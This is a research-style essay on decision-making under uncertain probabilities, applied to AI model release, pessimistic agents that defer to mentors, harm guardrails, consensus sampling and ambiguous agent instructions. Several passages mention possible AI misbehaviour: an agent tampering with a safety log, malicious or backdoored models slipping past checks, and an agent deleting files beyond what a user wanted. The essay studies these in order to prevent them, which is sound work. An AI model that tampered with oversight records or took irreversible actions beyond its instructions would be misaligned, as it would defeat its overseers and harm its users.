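An option is E-admissible if there is at least one probability in the set on which it does at least as well as all its rivals. An option is maximal if it does at least as well as each rival on some probability in the set, which can be a different one for each rival. Every E-admissible option is therefore maximal, but a maximal option may not be the best on any probability.

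*Skeptical binary inferences in multi-label problems with sets of probabilities* (2022) calls both maximality and E-admissibility skeptical, although E-admissibility is credulous in the sense used above. Both labels are accurate, because E-admissibility rejects an option only when, under every probability, some other option is better.

### Four ways to release a model

Suppose a developer is deciding how to release an AI model and thinks the probability of serious harm is between 1% and 10%. The developer could deploy the model fully, release part of it, release it to a restricted group, or withhold it. For simplicity, the probability is the same for all four options, which differ only in their gains if no serious harm occurs and their losses if it does.

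| Option | Payoff without harm | Payoff with harm | Expected value at 1% | Expected value at 10% | Best when the probability is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 10 | −100 | 8.90 | −1.00 | Below 5.9% |
| Partial release | 5 | −39 | 4.56 | 0.60 | Never |
| Restricted release | 4 | −5 | 3.91 | 3.10 | Above 5.9% |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never |

No option is best at every probability in the range, so none is acceptable under the strictest rule. Deploying and restricted release are each best in part of the range, so both are E-admissible.

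Partial release is maximal but not E-admissible. It is maximal because it beats restricted release when the probability is below 2.9% and beats deploying when it is above 7.6%, so neither alternative is better across the whole range. It is not E-admissible, even though the developer might see it as a sensible compromise, because some other option is better at every probability in the range. Deploying is better below 7.6%, and restricted release is better above that.

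Gamma-maximin chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Each option's lowest value occurs at 10%, except for withholding, whose value is always zero. Restricted release has the highest minimum, at 3.10.

Partial release would no longer be maximal if the developer could toss a fair coin to choose between deploying and restricted release. The expected value of the coin toss would run from 6.41 at 1% down to 1.05 at 10%, beating partial release at every probability in between. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, cite a more general theorem of Walley's. If the agent may randomize among its options, and the set of probabilities is convex and includes its boundary, E-admissibility and maximality select the same options. But many developers would hesitate to decide a release by coin toss,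 and without that option the two rules differ.

The developer still has to choose between the two E-admissible options. Levi's answer, slightly simplified, is to set the probabilities aside at this point and pick the option whose worst payoff is better. That is restricted release, which could lose at most 5, while deploying could lose 100. Susanna Rinard, in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, instead holds that an action is definitely permissible if it is permissible under every probability in the set, definitely impermissible if it is permissible under none, and indeterminate if it is permissible under only some. Withholding and partial release are therefore definitely impermissible, while the status of deploying and restricted release is indeterminate. This describes the developer's position accurately but doesn't select an option.

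More testing might settle the question. If it narrowed the range to between 1% and 5%, all four rules would select deploying, which would be best at every probability in that range. If it narrowed the range to between 7% and 10%, they would all select restricted release. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, considers it an advantage of E-admissibility and maximality that more precise beliefs leave fewer options. Gamma-maximin usually selects a single option even when the agent knows nothing about the probabilities, so its selection doesn't show how much the agent knows.

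### Objections to the rules

Gamma-maximin can select an option that isn't best on any probability. Schervish and colleagues compare a bet that pays 1 if some event happens, a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't, and a certain payment of 0.4. The event, say, rain tomorrow, has a probability between 25% and 75%. Whatever the probability, one of the bets is worth at least 0.5, so the certain payment is never best. But each bet could be worth as little as 0.25, so Gamma-maximin selects the payment. E-admissibility rejects the payment, and maximality allows all three options.

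*Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (2011) reports Walley's complaint that Gamma-maximin is too conservative. By contrast, *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) suggests that Levi's method may not be risk-averse enough in some situations. Levi considers safety only after discarding every option that isn't E-admissible, so he would never consider the guaranteed payment of 0.4. The same paper also suggests that Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin's worst-case rule may be too pessimistic.

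A more serious objection is that Gamma-maximin can make an agent act against its own plans, which Schervish and colleagues call sequential incoherence. In a variation on their bets, someone has a ticket that pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads and it rains, or if the coin lands tails and it stays dry. Before the toss, the ticket is worth exactly 0.5 whatever the chance of rain, so the owner turns down an offer of 0.4. Once the owner sees how the coin landed, the ticket is a bet on rain or a bet on dry weather, and its worst-case value is 0.25. The owner will now sell it for 0.4 whichever way the coin fell, so an owner who foresaw this would pay not to see the coin.

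E-admissibility can also permit a bad series of choices. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines an agent who is offered two bets in turn on some claim H. The first loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Suppose the agent's probability for H ranges from 10% to 90%. Declining the first bet is best if the probability is above 60%, and declining the second is best if it is below 40%. Each refusal is E-admissible on its own, so the agent may decline both bets and give up a certain $5. Someone with a single probability for H would never have reason to decline both.

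*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) concludes that perfectly rational agents always have precise probabilities. One response is to assess the two bets as a single plan, since taking both beats declining both whatever the probability. Elga considers several additional rules meant to prevent an agent from declining both bets and finds none appealing.

The example shows a danger in the advice to choose freely. The agent declines the first bet because of one view and the second because of an incompatible view, so no single view supports both refusals. John could make the same mistake by spending Friday morning on his paper, changing his mind at noon, and leaving too late to give the talk. Free choice is safer if an agent sticks with its choice until it learns something new.

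### Why caution doesn't always mean holding back

In the release example, no option is best on every probability the developer considers reasonable. A developer that requires such an option, and withholds the model when there is none, gets an expected value of 0. Restricted release is worth at least 3.10 on every one of those probabilities. The strictest rule, combined with the fallback that sounds safest, therefore leads to an option that E-admissibility, maximality and Gamma-maximin all reject.

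Withholding has the best payoff if harm occurs. Restricted release is worth 4 − 9p, where p is the probability of harm, so withholding is better once p is above 44%. A developer with no idea of the probability would have to consider everything from 0% to 100%, and Gamma-maximin, a worst-case rule, would then select withholding. If the range stops at 10%, the rule selects restricted release.

These figures also assume that withholding the model harms no one. If going without it would harm people, such as patients whose sepsis would go untreated, withholding would have a negative payoff, and the probability that the model causes harm would have to be higher still to justify withholding it.

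## Agents that act on the worst plausible model

An AI agent can apply a worst-case rule to its own actions at every step, whereas a developer might apply one only once, when releasing a model. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed such an agent for settings too complex for anyone to list every bad outcome in advance. The agent learns from rewards and keeps many world-models, each predicting what the agent will observe and how much reward it will receive after any series of actions. It gives each world-model a probability, then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probabilities of those that predict well and lower the rest.

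### The pessimistic agent

At each step, the agent ranks its world-models by probability and takes them from the top until their combined probability exceeds a fixed fraction β, such as 95%. It then looks for the policy, or complete plan of action, that does best in the worst of those models:

πᵝ = argmax over π of [ min over ν in Mᵝ of V(π, ν) ]

Here Mᵝ is the set of models the agent kept, and V(π, ν) is the expected future reward of policy π in model ν, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled between 0 and 1. This rule is Gamma-maximin with world-models instead of probability assignments.

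Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter had earlier described an optimistic agent, which replaces the minimum with a maximum and so follows the policy that does best in the most favorable model. Optimism makes this agent explore, whereas pessimism discourages trying anything new. Cohen and Hutter don't use the logicians' terms, but their pessimistic agent is skeptical, because it counts on a plan to earn at least a certain amount only if every model in the set predicts that it will. The optimistic agent is credulous, because it needs only one model to predict this.

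Suppose an agent runs a factory and is considering a new production process. It has four world-models.

| What the new process does | Probability | Value of the usual process | Value of the new process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works very well | 60% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Works well | 30% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Damages the machines | 8% | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Destroys the factory | 2% | 0.6 | 0 |

With β at 95%, the agent keeps the first three models and stays with the usual process, because the new one could be worth as little as 0.1. With β at 85%, it keeps only the first two models and switches, because the new process is worth at least 0.8 in both. An optimist would switch in either case. An agent that averaged over all four models would also switch, since the new process is worth 0.79 on average.

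A high β could stop the agent from ever discovering good strategies. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a mentor, either a human or a policy already known to be safe, who can choose actions for it. To decide whether to defer, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one hypothesis about the mentor's behavior, according to their current probabilities. It then calculates how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. The agent defers if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero.

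In the factory, the agent might draw the first world-model and a mentor who would use the new process. The mentor's value is then 0.9, and the agent's worst-case value is 0.6. If the margin is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, which is one of the paper's options, the agent hands over control 15% of the time.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also surpass the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and an action that earns 0.5, the agent learns to take the better one more than half the time.

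### Respecting precedent

The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event, μ the true world-model and w(μ) the probability the agent gave μ at the start. Then, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w(μ)),

the agent never causes E for the first time, where c is a constant that depends on E. Either the mentor causes it first or it never happens.

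The proof uses a second world-model that makes the same predictions as the true model, μ, until E happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. Before E happens, observations can't distinguish the two models, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed. If β is high enough, the second model stays in the agent's set, and every plan that would trigger E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore picks another plan. If every plan has a worst-case value of zero, it calls the mentor.

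This works for events that the designers never thought of and couldn't define, because the agent treats every sufficiently simple new event as a possible disaster and needs no concept of a bad event. But the theorem applies to good events too, so the caution that prevents new kinds of accidents may also keep the agent from finding a new kind of cure. The protection also ends once the mentor has caused the event, since the agent then has a precedent for it.

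The constant c is the twin's starting probability divided by that of the truth, so c · w(μ) is the twin's starting probability. If that is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter point out that the agent could watch the mentor act for a while before taking over, which could make the true model much more probable.

The theorem also depends on several assumptions:

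- The true world-model is in the agent's collection, and the mentor's actual policy is among those the agent considers.
- The collection contains the twin. This requires that a program can recognize E within the limits on time and memory that apply to the other world-models.
- The true rewards always stay above some positive minimum.

To conclude that a catastrophe probably won't happen at all, the designers also have to trust the mentor not to cause it.

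The biggest practical obstacle is computation. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent can run only with very simple collections of models. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) applies pessimism to a set of models that is easier to handle. It starts from one learned model and counts another as plausible if its predictions stay within a margin of the learned model's. The margin is wider where the learned model is less certain.

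### Caution from a large possible loss

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets similar caution from a simpler agent that averages over its world-models. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its world-models allow for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent is wary of anything new, because its world-models allow for a large loss but only a small gain.

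Suppose L is 99, the agent currently expects 0.8, and a new plan would bring either 1 or −99. If p is the probability of the bad outcome, the new plan has an expected value of 1 − 100p, so the agent rejects it whenever p is above 0.2%. An improbable world-model can therefore make the agent reject a plan without having to pass a cut-off, if the loss it predicts is large enough.

A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. Mentors also take over at random for stretches of time, so that the agent can learn what they would achieve. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that unprecedented events simple enough for a short program to detect happen only when a mentor causes them. They also show that over T steps, the number of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than the best of several mentors grows only about as fast as T^(2/3). Cohen and Hutter had proved only that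 their agent would eventually catch up with a single mentor.

However, the mentors' workload shrinks slowly. With the schedule in Ebtekar and Cohen's theorem and a discount factor of 0.99 (each step of delay makes a reward count for 1% less), the random stretches alone would leave mentors choosing about 70% of the actions around the millionth step and about 26% around the billionth.

### A guardrail that uses the most worried theory

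Developers could also leave the agent as it is and add a guardrail that blocks its most dangerous actions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) illustrate their guardrail with a committee whose members hold different theories of the world that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the probability that an action will cause harm, low estimates from the others may pull the average below the correct one. If it uses the highest estimate instead, it can't underestimate the risk, because the highest estimate is at least as high as the correct one.

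In practice some theories are more plausible than others, so the guardrail considers only a plausible set. It ranks the theories by their current probabilities P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, and keeps the nth theory if

Pₙ ≥ α · (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ).

A smaller α keeps more theories. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's starting probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the following holds at every step:

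true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm on any theory in the set.

The guardrail blocks an action if the right-hand side exceeds a threshold C. This makes it skeptical about safety, since one plausible theory that predicts harm is enough to block the action.

The choice of α can matter more than the use of a worst case. Suppose the probability that the new process injures someone is 0, 1%, 40% and 95% under the four factory models, in the order of the table. The average, weighted by each model's probability, is 5.4%.

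| α | Models kept | Highest probability of injury |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | First two | 1% |
| 0.05 | First three | 40% |
| 0.01 | All four | 95% |

With C at 5%, a guardrail based on the average would block the new process. The worst-case guardrail with α at 0.1 would allow it, because it excludes both models that predict serious danger. A worst-case rule over a small set of models can therefore be less cautious than an average over all the models.

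### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a ten-armed "bandit", a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payoffs. Each arm had ten features that the agent could see, and a hidden string of ten zeros and ones determined which features counted toward the arm's average payoff. The bandit exploded if a single payoff exceeded a limit, so the arms with the highest average payoffs were also the most likely to set off an explosion. An episode ended after 25 steps, or earlier if the bandit exploded or the guardrail rejected every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail.

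| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| Worst case, α close to 0 | Rejected almost every action, so few deaths and little reward |
| Worst case, middling α | Similar to averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Worst case, α close to 1 | Rarely rejected an action, so frequent deaths |
| Average over all theories | No deaths at low thresholds, frequent deaths at higher ones |
| Knowledge of the true theory | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at C = 10% |

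The last row shows a problem with any threshold that applies to one action at a time. If an agent takes 25 actions that each have a 10% chance of causing an explosion, there is a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

The test gives little reason to prefer the worst-case guardrail to averaging. The guardrail was too cautious to be useful when α was close to 0, and when α was large it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The formal guarantee doesn't help at intermediate values, because there are 1,024 possible hidden strings, all equally likely at the start. A 95% guarantee therefore requires α to be below about 0.00005, and the theorem guarantees nothing once α is above about 0.001.

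But the test also suited averaging unusually well. The computer chose the hidden string uniformly at random, and the agent began with the same distribution, so its average was the correct probability given what it had seen. In a real deployment, the starting probabilities may be badly wrong. A true theory that starts out improbable would barely affect the average, but it could still block an action if α were small enough to keep it in the set. The bandit test doesn't measure this advantage.

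### Harm that no record shows

Worst-case reasoning also helps when the data can't settle what "harm" means. Suppose one theory defines harm as people getting hurt, and another defines it as the safety log recording that people got hurt. As long as the log is accurate, both theories predict the same data, so no amount of experience will favor the first. Bengio and colleagues show that with a small enough α, both theories are very likely to stay in the plausible set until the log first fails. If tampering with the log is harmful under the first theory, the guardrail can block the agent's first attempt to tamper.

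In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) apply Cohen and Hutter's pessimism to the rules an AI must follow. If it is unclear whether a plan would violate someone's rights, the AI should assume the stricter reading and either choose an option that is permissible on every plausible reading or ask a human. They count doing nothing as such an option only where it is safe. They also want the tolerated risk of a violation to be extremely low but above zero, because almost every action carries some risk and a limit of zero would leave the AI unable to act.

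Some overcaution can be unavoidable even when the rule is perfectly clear. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers language models that can produce any finite text, and policies for which no algorithm can always determine whether a text violates them. It proves that a guardrail that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permissible ones. The proof doesn't show how often users would encounter these mistakes, and other policies can still be enforced exactly.

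### LawZero's honest predictor

A guardrail is only as reliable as its estimates of harm, and an AI system that produces those estimates might have goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), from LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, addresses this danger with a system called Scientist AI. Its core predictor estimates how likely statements are to be true. Training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers, so it has no direct incentive to steer events. The training data also separates facts from claims by recording most text as "someone claimed this" instead of treating it as true.

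The predictor approximates a Bayesian average over the possibilities, so this guardrail doesn't rely on the theory that predicts the most harm. It compares the predicted chance of harm with and without the system's answer, and withholds the answer if giving it raises that chance too much. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of harm with the system's advice and a 30% chance without it. A guardrail that blocked any answer with more than a 10% chance of harm would withhold the advice, but Scientist AI's guardrail would release it because withholding it is more dangerous.

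The central theorem states that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous even with the guardrail in place. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper argues that these predictors are extremely rare among all possible ones and that nothing in the training selects for them. The theorem assumes both points. The paper also specifies what the system for separating facts from claims must do, but not how to build it.

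The two guardrail papers cover different risks. The 2024 bound limits the harm on the true theory, even if that theory currently looks improbable. The 2026 theorem measures safety by what the available evidence supports, so even a completely honest predictor could miss a hazard that the data doesn't reveal. Bengio and colleagues also exclude deliberate misuse and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. LawZero presents the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee.

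### Releasing only what several models might have written

Some dangers can't be found by inspecting an output at all. A long program may contain a deliberate security flaw that no reviewer could spot, for instance. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose comparing how likely several models were to produce the output. Suppose there are k models and at least s of them are safe, though nobody knows which. The algorithm works as follows:

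1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write a response y.
2. Calculate the probability with which each model would have written exactly y.
3. Release y with probability (average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).
4. If y isn't released, start again. After R failed rounds, abstain.

Suppose two of three models are safe. If each of the three would write y with probability 2%, the ratio is 1 and the algorithm always releases y. If one would write y with probability 20% and the other two with probability 0.01% each, the ratio is about 0.0015, so the algorithm almost always rejects y.

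Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of releasing an unsafe response is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. If each of those models has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an unsafe response and R is 10, the chance of releasing one is at most one in 100,000, however malicious the other models are. The bound holds for any definition of "unsafe", so nobody has to supply one.

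The parameter s sets how much agreement the algorithm requires. If s equals k, the ratio is always 1, and the algorithm releases whatever the first randomly chosen model writes, which amounts to the rule of choice. If s equals 1, only the lowest probability counts, so a single model can block a response by giving it a probability of zero. This is close to skeptical acceptance, but it lets one malicious model make the algorithm abstain every time.

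### When the models don't overlap

The probability of abstaining is (1 − Z)ᴿ, where Z measures how much the models' outputs overlap. Z is the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give a response, summed over all possible responses. In one of the paper's examples, two safe models out of three overlap enough to make Z at least 0.1. The algorithm then abstains at most 35% of the time with R = 10 and at most 0.5% of the time with R = 50. But raising R from 10 to 50 also raises the limit on risk fivefold.

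Kalai and colleagues tried the algorithm on 30 prompts for images, with two ordinary sources and one unsafe one.

| Method | Unsafe outputs | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a source at random | 33% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 0% | 37% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 0% | 23% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 0% | 10% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 4 | 0% | 0% |

They describe this as a sanity check on a deliberately simple case. With only 30 prompts, zero unsafe outputs is still compatible with a true rate of up to 12%.

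With longer text, the algorithm may abstain even when the safe models agree in substance. Two models may give the same advice in different words, and each may be extremely unlikely to produce the other's exact sentences. Overlap is more likely for yes-or-no answers, chemical formulas and other tightly constrained outputs.

The algorithm will also usually reject an excellent answer that only one model would have written, because it can't distinguish a model that is better than the rest from a harmful one. Kalai and colleagues consider this drawback unavoidable. Requiring agreement also gives no protection if every model has the same weakness. A hidden backdoor in one model is unlikely to affect the others, but some jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safety training, work on many models.

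*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (December 2025) proposes a version that never abstains. If all R rounds fail, it returns one of the rejected responses that came closest to release. In tests on simulated groups of models, the share of runs that ended with a response from a safe model rose from 12.6% to 77.4%, and abstentions fell from 75.8% to zero.

Those figures also imply a drawback the paper doesn't emphasize. The original algorithm returned a response from an unsafe model in the remaining 11.7% of runs, whereas the new one did so in 22.6%. Such a response isn't necessarily harmful, but a user who would rather have no answer than a bad one may prefer the original. The new version's risk bound also includes an extra term for cases where every round fails. When the models barely overlap, this happens in nearly every case, so the bound gives little protection where the original would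 have abstained.

### Heaven or hell

Abstaining and planning for the worst can both fail when an agent has to learn by acting. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "heaven or hell" problem. An agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, but the agent has no evidence about which is which. It can't safely try either action, but avoiding either one could mean missing the high reward.

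There are two equally plausible world-models here, and each action leads to hell in one of them. Both actions have the same worst case and the same best case, so neither pessimism nor optimism helps the agent choose. It needs another source of information, and Plaut and colleagues let it ask a mentor.

The algorithm first uses an ordinary learning method to suggest an action. The agent then looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor demonstrated that action. If that situation is similar enough to the current one, the agent takes the action. If not, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do. A self-driving car might handle a familiar junction alone but ask its backup driver about a flooded road.

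Plaut and colleagues prove that the number of questions the agent asks and its regret (the total reward it loses compared with the mentor) both grow more slowly than the number of steps. The average loss per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks therefore fall towards zero.

They measure regret by starting the agent and the mentor in the same place and letting them act separately. If the mentor ends up in heaven and the agent in hell, the agent's regret is very large. Many earlier guarantees, including Cohen and Hutter's, compare the two from wherever the agent has ended up. An agent already in hell does as well as anyone could by that measure, because nobody can get out. Cohen and Hutter's performance result therefore doesn't protect against such mistakes, though their separate theorem on unprecedented events does.

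### What the guarantee requires

The most important assumption is local generalization, which means that an action the mentor considers right in one situation must be nearly as good in a similar one. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the agent would need a measure of similarity that treated the two spots as very different.

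The agent must also measure similarity perfectly, observe its situation completely, and know a suitably limited class of policies that includes the mentor's. Detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is still an open problem. The mentor must be available whenever the agent asks for help. The result guarantees only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor may also be careless.

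The number of questions can also be very large. If n numbers describe each situation, the limit on questions grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 questions over a million steps when n is 1, and about 534,000 when n is 10. Plaut and colleagues suggest that giving the agent some examples before it starts could reduce the number considerably.

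In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) considers what an agent can do without a mentor. The agent begins with a policy that works well in familiar situations, and it can abstain in unfamiliar ones. If it always acts in the first unfamiliar situation it encounters, its expected loss can be infinite. The proposed algorithm therefore experiments only when it can guarantee that a mistake wouldn't be catastrophic, which in practice means in situations not too different from the ones it knows. The algorithm requires abstention to be safe, so it wouldn't help an agent that must immediately choose between two unknown actions.

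## Following instructions that have several readings

An agent can know exactly how the world works and still be unsure what its user wants. Suppose a researcher tells an AI agent to "clean up the old experiment files". The folder holds logs, which record what happened in each experiment, and checkpoints, which are saved copies of the AI models that the experiments trained. The researcher could sensibly mean any of three things:

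1. Archive the logs by moving them to a storage folder.
2. Delete the logs.
3. Delete the logs and the checkpoints.

Each reading is a complete, coherent position on what the researcher wants, so it can serve as a view. The works on AI agents discussed below don't use the logicians' terms, but the skeptical and credulous rules apply to readings as they do to extensions. The agent can limit itself to what all three readings support, pick one reading and carry it out in full, take a step it can undo later, or ask the researcher.

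### Permitted on every reading or required on every reading

A reading of an instruction can support an action by requiring it or by permitting it. An action is *required* on a reading if a researcher who meant that reading would consider the job unfinished without it. It is *permitted* if they wouldn't object to it, and *forbidden* if they would.

| Action | "Archive the logs" | "Delete the logs" | "Delete logs and checkpoints" |
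|---|---|---|---|
| List the old files | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Get the old logs out of the folder | Required | Required | Required |
| Move the logs to storage | Required | Permitted | Permitted |
| Delete the logs | Forbidden | Required | Required |
| Delete the checkpoints | Forbidden | Forbidden | Required |

All three readings require the agent to get the old logs out of the folder, which it can do only by moving or deleting them, but the readings don't all require the same one. An agent that did only what every reading requires couldn't choose between the two, like John with his obligation to help one friend or the other. All three readings permit it to list the files and move the logs, but they also permit it to list the files 50 times, so the agent can't decide what to do from permission alone.

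A better rule is to do whatever at least one reading requires, provided every reading permits it. Here that means moving the logs to storage. The rule is credulous about what the researcher wants done and skeptical about what they would tolerate, much as Prakken's rule is skeptical about facts and credulous about options. An agent that was credulous about both would delete the checkpoints, because one reading requires it.

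Even the better rule sometimes leaves the agent with no useful action. If the logs contain patients' names, a researcher who wants the logs deleted may object to keeping a copy in storage. Moving the logs then conflicts with two readings, and deleting them conflicts with the third, so the agent can't get them out of the folder without risking an objection. It needs a fallback, such as asking the researcher.

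### When a question is worth the interruption

The rule also leaves out how likely each reading is and how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose the three readings have probabilities of 50%, 35% and 15%, and measure harm by how many minutes the researcher loses. They lose 200 minutes if logs they wanted are deleted, and 3,000 if checkpoints are deleted, because they have to train the models again. If the agent keeps something they wanted deleted, they spend 5 minutes fixing this. Answering a question takes them 3 minutes, and we assume for now that they always answer correctly.

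| Response | Wanted logs archived (50%) | Wanted logs deleted (35%) | Wanted both deleted (15%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the logs to storage | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Delete the logs | 200 | 0 | 5 | 100.75 |
| Delete both | 3,200 | 3,000 | 0 | 2,650 |
| Ask first | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Moving the logs narrowly beats asking. In general, let P(r) be the probability of reading r, c(a, r) the cost of action a if r is correct, and q the cost of a question. If the right action costs nothing, the agent should ask when

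q < min over a of Σ P(r) · c(a, r), summed over the readings r.

An agent often doesn't need to ask a question if it can take a step that it can undo, but such a step can still waste a lot of time. If the disk is nearly full, keeping unwanted files might crash another experiment overnight and waste 65 minutes instead of 5. The expected loss from moving the logs is then 32.5 minutes, so the agent should ask.

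If the agent can't move files and must either delete them or ask, it should ask when there is more than a 1.5% chance that the researcher wants the logs, or more than a 0.1% chance that they want the checkpoints. An agent that is 99% sure the checkpoints can be deleted should still ask, because a 1% chance of losing 3,000 minutes is an expected loss of 30 minutes.

Picking the most probable reading is safe in the table because that reading also happens to be the mildest. If the first two probabilities were swapped, the agent would delete the logs, with an expected loss of about 71 minutes, while asking a question would still take only 3.

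A partial answer can be enough. If the researcher replies only "yes, delete the logs", two readings remain, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. Both require deleting the logs, so the agent can delete them. Leaving the checkpoints alone would lose an expected 1.5 minutes, which is less than a second question would take.

### Asking until one option remains

These calculations need accurate probabilities, and language models often put too much confidence in one reading. KnowNo, a 2023 system for robots that plan with a language model, corrects for this with a statistical method called conformal prediction. In outline, the method works like this:

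1. Collect example instructions and have people mark the right option for each.
2. Record the probability that the model gives to the right option in each example.
3. Find a cut-off that the right option reaches in a chosen share of the examples, such as 85%.
4. For a new instruction, keep every option whose probability reaches the cut-off. Act if one option remains, and ask if there are several.

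If the new instructions resemble the examples, the remaining options will include the right one at least 85% of the time. In the clean-up case, a 20% cut-off keeps the first two readings, so the agent asks. A 40% cut-off keeps only the first, so it archives the logs. An overconfident model often gives the right option a low probability, which lowers the cut-off and makes the agent ask more. This is skeptical acceptance, because the agent acts only when no rival option remains.

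Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, point out that KnowNo assumes the robot can carry out any plan it chooses. Their system does not make this assumption. The robot generates ten possible movements, a learned simulator predicts where each would lead, and a Gemini model describes the results in words. A second Gemini model then gives a probability to each distinct result and to "none of the above". If only one movement passes the probability cut-off, the robot carries it out. If several options pass, it asks the user what they meant. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks a person to take the controls and correct it, then learns from the correction.

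The system gets better probabilities by explicitly considering readings of the instruction. For example, if the instruction is to put a block in the hole on the user's "dominant-hand side", the model estimates how likely the user is to be right-handed or left-handed, then judges how well each movement fits each possibility. This helps when all ten movements put the block in the right-hand hole, because without this step a model strongly favors that hole and overlooks the possibility that the user is left-handed.

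Yuan and colleagues tested the system on a simulated task and on two tasks with a real robot arm, which had to put a cup in one of two bins or a block in one of two holes. Each task had 40 test instructions, half of them clear and half ambiguous, such as "move the cup to a bin". On the cup task, an earlier system that never asked questions raised the success rate by 45 percentage points on clear instructions but by only 15 on ambiguous ones, because its model was overconfident. Letting the robot ask questions added another 15 points on the ambiguous instructions, though the sample was small and this amounts to three more successes in 20 trials.

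The target in these tests was 85%, which is fine for a cup but not for checkpoints, where the figures above justify a question even at a 0.1% risk. Conformal prediction also needs many examples to guarantee a low error rate. With N examples, it can't guarantee a rate below 1/(N + 1) unless it keeps every option, in which case the agent always asks. Yuan and colleagues used 80 examples, so they could guarantee 1.2% at best, and 0.1% would take 999. The guarantee is also an average over all instructions, so an agent could do much worse on the few that involve deleting something.

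### OpenAI's guidance on unclear requests

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes almost the same example. A user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To prevent this, OpenAI wants the model to identify which possible actions depend on a guess about what the user wants, and to ask for clarification where that makes sense. In the clean-up case, deleting the logs depends on such a guess, but listing the files doesn't. OpenAI also asks for extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

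Under the same document, a model that can't tell whether a user has changed the subject should lean towards assuming that the earlier context still applies. Suppose the researcher mentioned that morning that an auditor wants to see every record. The agent should assume that this still matters, which rules out both readings that involve deletion.

OpenAI doesn't want its agents to ask about every missing detail. Before it revised its Model Spec in October 2026, it expected them to fill in details themselves while controlling the side effects. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

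*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions of the spec. Under the new one, the model should cover every reading of an ambiguous question if it can, seek clarification or offer a safer alternative where necessary, and check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection. A chatbot can easily cover every reading by explaining both how to archive logs and how to delete them, but an agent can't both keep the logs and delete them.

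The new version warns against taking instructions too literally, but also against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". In one of OpenAI's examples, the model can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision. By the same reasoning, the agent could warn the researcher that the checkpoints would be expensive to replace. If the researcher then clearly asks it to delete them, the agent shouldn't keep them, even if it expects the researcher to be grateful later.

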